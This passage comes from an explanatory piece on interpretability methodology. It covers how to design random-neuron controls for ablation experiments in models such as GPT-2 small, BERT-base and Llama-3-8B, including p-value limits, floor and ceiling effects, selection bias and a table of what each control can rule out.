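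The choice of 320 draws makes sense given the correction. With 16 tests, the lowest p-value must be at most 0.05/16 = 0.003125, and the lowest possible with 320 draws is 1/321 = 0.003115. Wilam's main comparison used 200 random sets, so its lowest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005, and no case could have passed this correction.

Wilam reports that a few random sets happened to include neurons that the model depends on, and that the spread kept growing with the number of draws. The size of the sets probably helps to explain this. Each set contains 5% of the neurons, so a particular neuron has a 1 in 20 chance of being in it. The chance is 1 in 400 for two particular neurons together and 1 in 8,000 for three. If the model fails only when it loses several neurons together, more draws can include rarer combinations that cause a failure. Because the spread kept growing, Wilam did not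 express the results in standard deviations of the random sets.

An earlier run with 20 random sets gave nearly the same medians, 0.40 at the end of training and 0.27 instead of 0.25 partway through. Twenty draws can be enough to estimate a typical difference across many cases, but they give little information about how bad the worst random sets are.

The 20-set run also shows why size needs matching. To judge whether an activation was unusually high, Wilam compared it with the neuron's normal range for the same kind of token at a similar point in the prompt. Using one range for all positions instead also selected neurons that were active only because of the token's position in the text. The margin over random neurons still rose from 0.40 to 0.73, so a larger margin is not evidence of a better selection method.

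A random set of neurons may match even a very large effect. Tighidet and colleagues also fixed neurons at unusually high values, up to three standard deviations above their means. In Llama-3-8B, doing this to about ten entropy neurons changed the source of the answer on 99.5% of prompts. But this result was at the 99th percentile of the 100 random sets, so at least one of them apparently had about as large an effect.

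### Floors, ceilings and new prompts

A control can also mislead through a floor effect, where a measure is already so low that it can't fall further, which makes neurons look more specific than they are. GPT-2 small's accuracy on arithmetic, for example, is 0%. Measured by accuracy, Huang's chosen heads might have appeared to affect copying but not arithmetic. But ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer on arithmetic by about 0.27, two thirds of the drop on copying.

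When accuracy starts near 100%, it can hide the harm done by removing random neurons. Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 5 logits on every question. Removing the target neurons lowers the lead by 5.5, and removing random neurons lowers it by 4.5. Accuracy falls to zero in the first case and stays at 100% in the second, even though the harm is nearly the same. Huang's use of log-probability avoids both problems.

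Choosing and testing neurons on the same prompts creates a different bias. If none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had any effect and every measured drop were noise, the five heads with the largest drops would still average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero. Among BERT-base's 36,864 neurons, the top five would average nearly four. On new prompts, the expected drop would be zero in both cases.

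Huang therefore chose the heads using 100 copying prompts and measured their effect on another 100. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so the choice didn't depend on which prompts were in the first half. But Huang selected these heads because ablating them did harm, so it is unsurprising that ablating them also did more harm than ablating random heads on the new prompts.

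The 1,000 random draws took almost no extra compute, because Huang had already removed each head on its own and only had to average the measured effects in random groups of five. This is a sensible shortcut, but it misses any effect that appears only when several heads are removed at once, so it would not reveal backup heads or keystone units that fail together.

A random control won't reveal that the experimenter has ablated the wrong thing, because the same error affects both targets and controls, and the comparison between them can still look normal. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the contributions of all its heads. The effects of this faulty ablation had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of the correct one, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

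### What each control can rule out

The table assumes that ablating the target neurons did much more harm than the control ablation. It lists one explanation that this result makes less likely and one that is still possible.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of random neurons | Removing any set of this size does as much harm | The targets are more active, or in a more sensitive place |
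| Random neurons from the same layers and matrices | The harm comes from where the targets are | The targets are more active |
| Random neurons with similar activations | The targets are simply louder | Their outgoing weights are longer, or point the same way |
| Random sets that remove an equally long vector | The ablation of the targets removes more | The whole model depends on the targets |
| Random neurons shifted equally far from their usual values | Any unusual activation does as much harm | The same shift changes the residual stream more for the targets |
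| Other neurons that the same method picked | The method finds harmful neurons whatever the fact | The targets also serve related facts |
| The same ablation tested on other facts | The ablation damages the whole model | The other facts were harder to lose |
| New prompts about the same fact | The targets did well by luck on the original prompts | The method selected the targets for doing harm |
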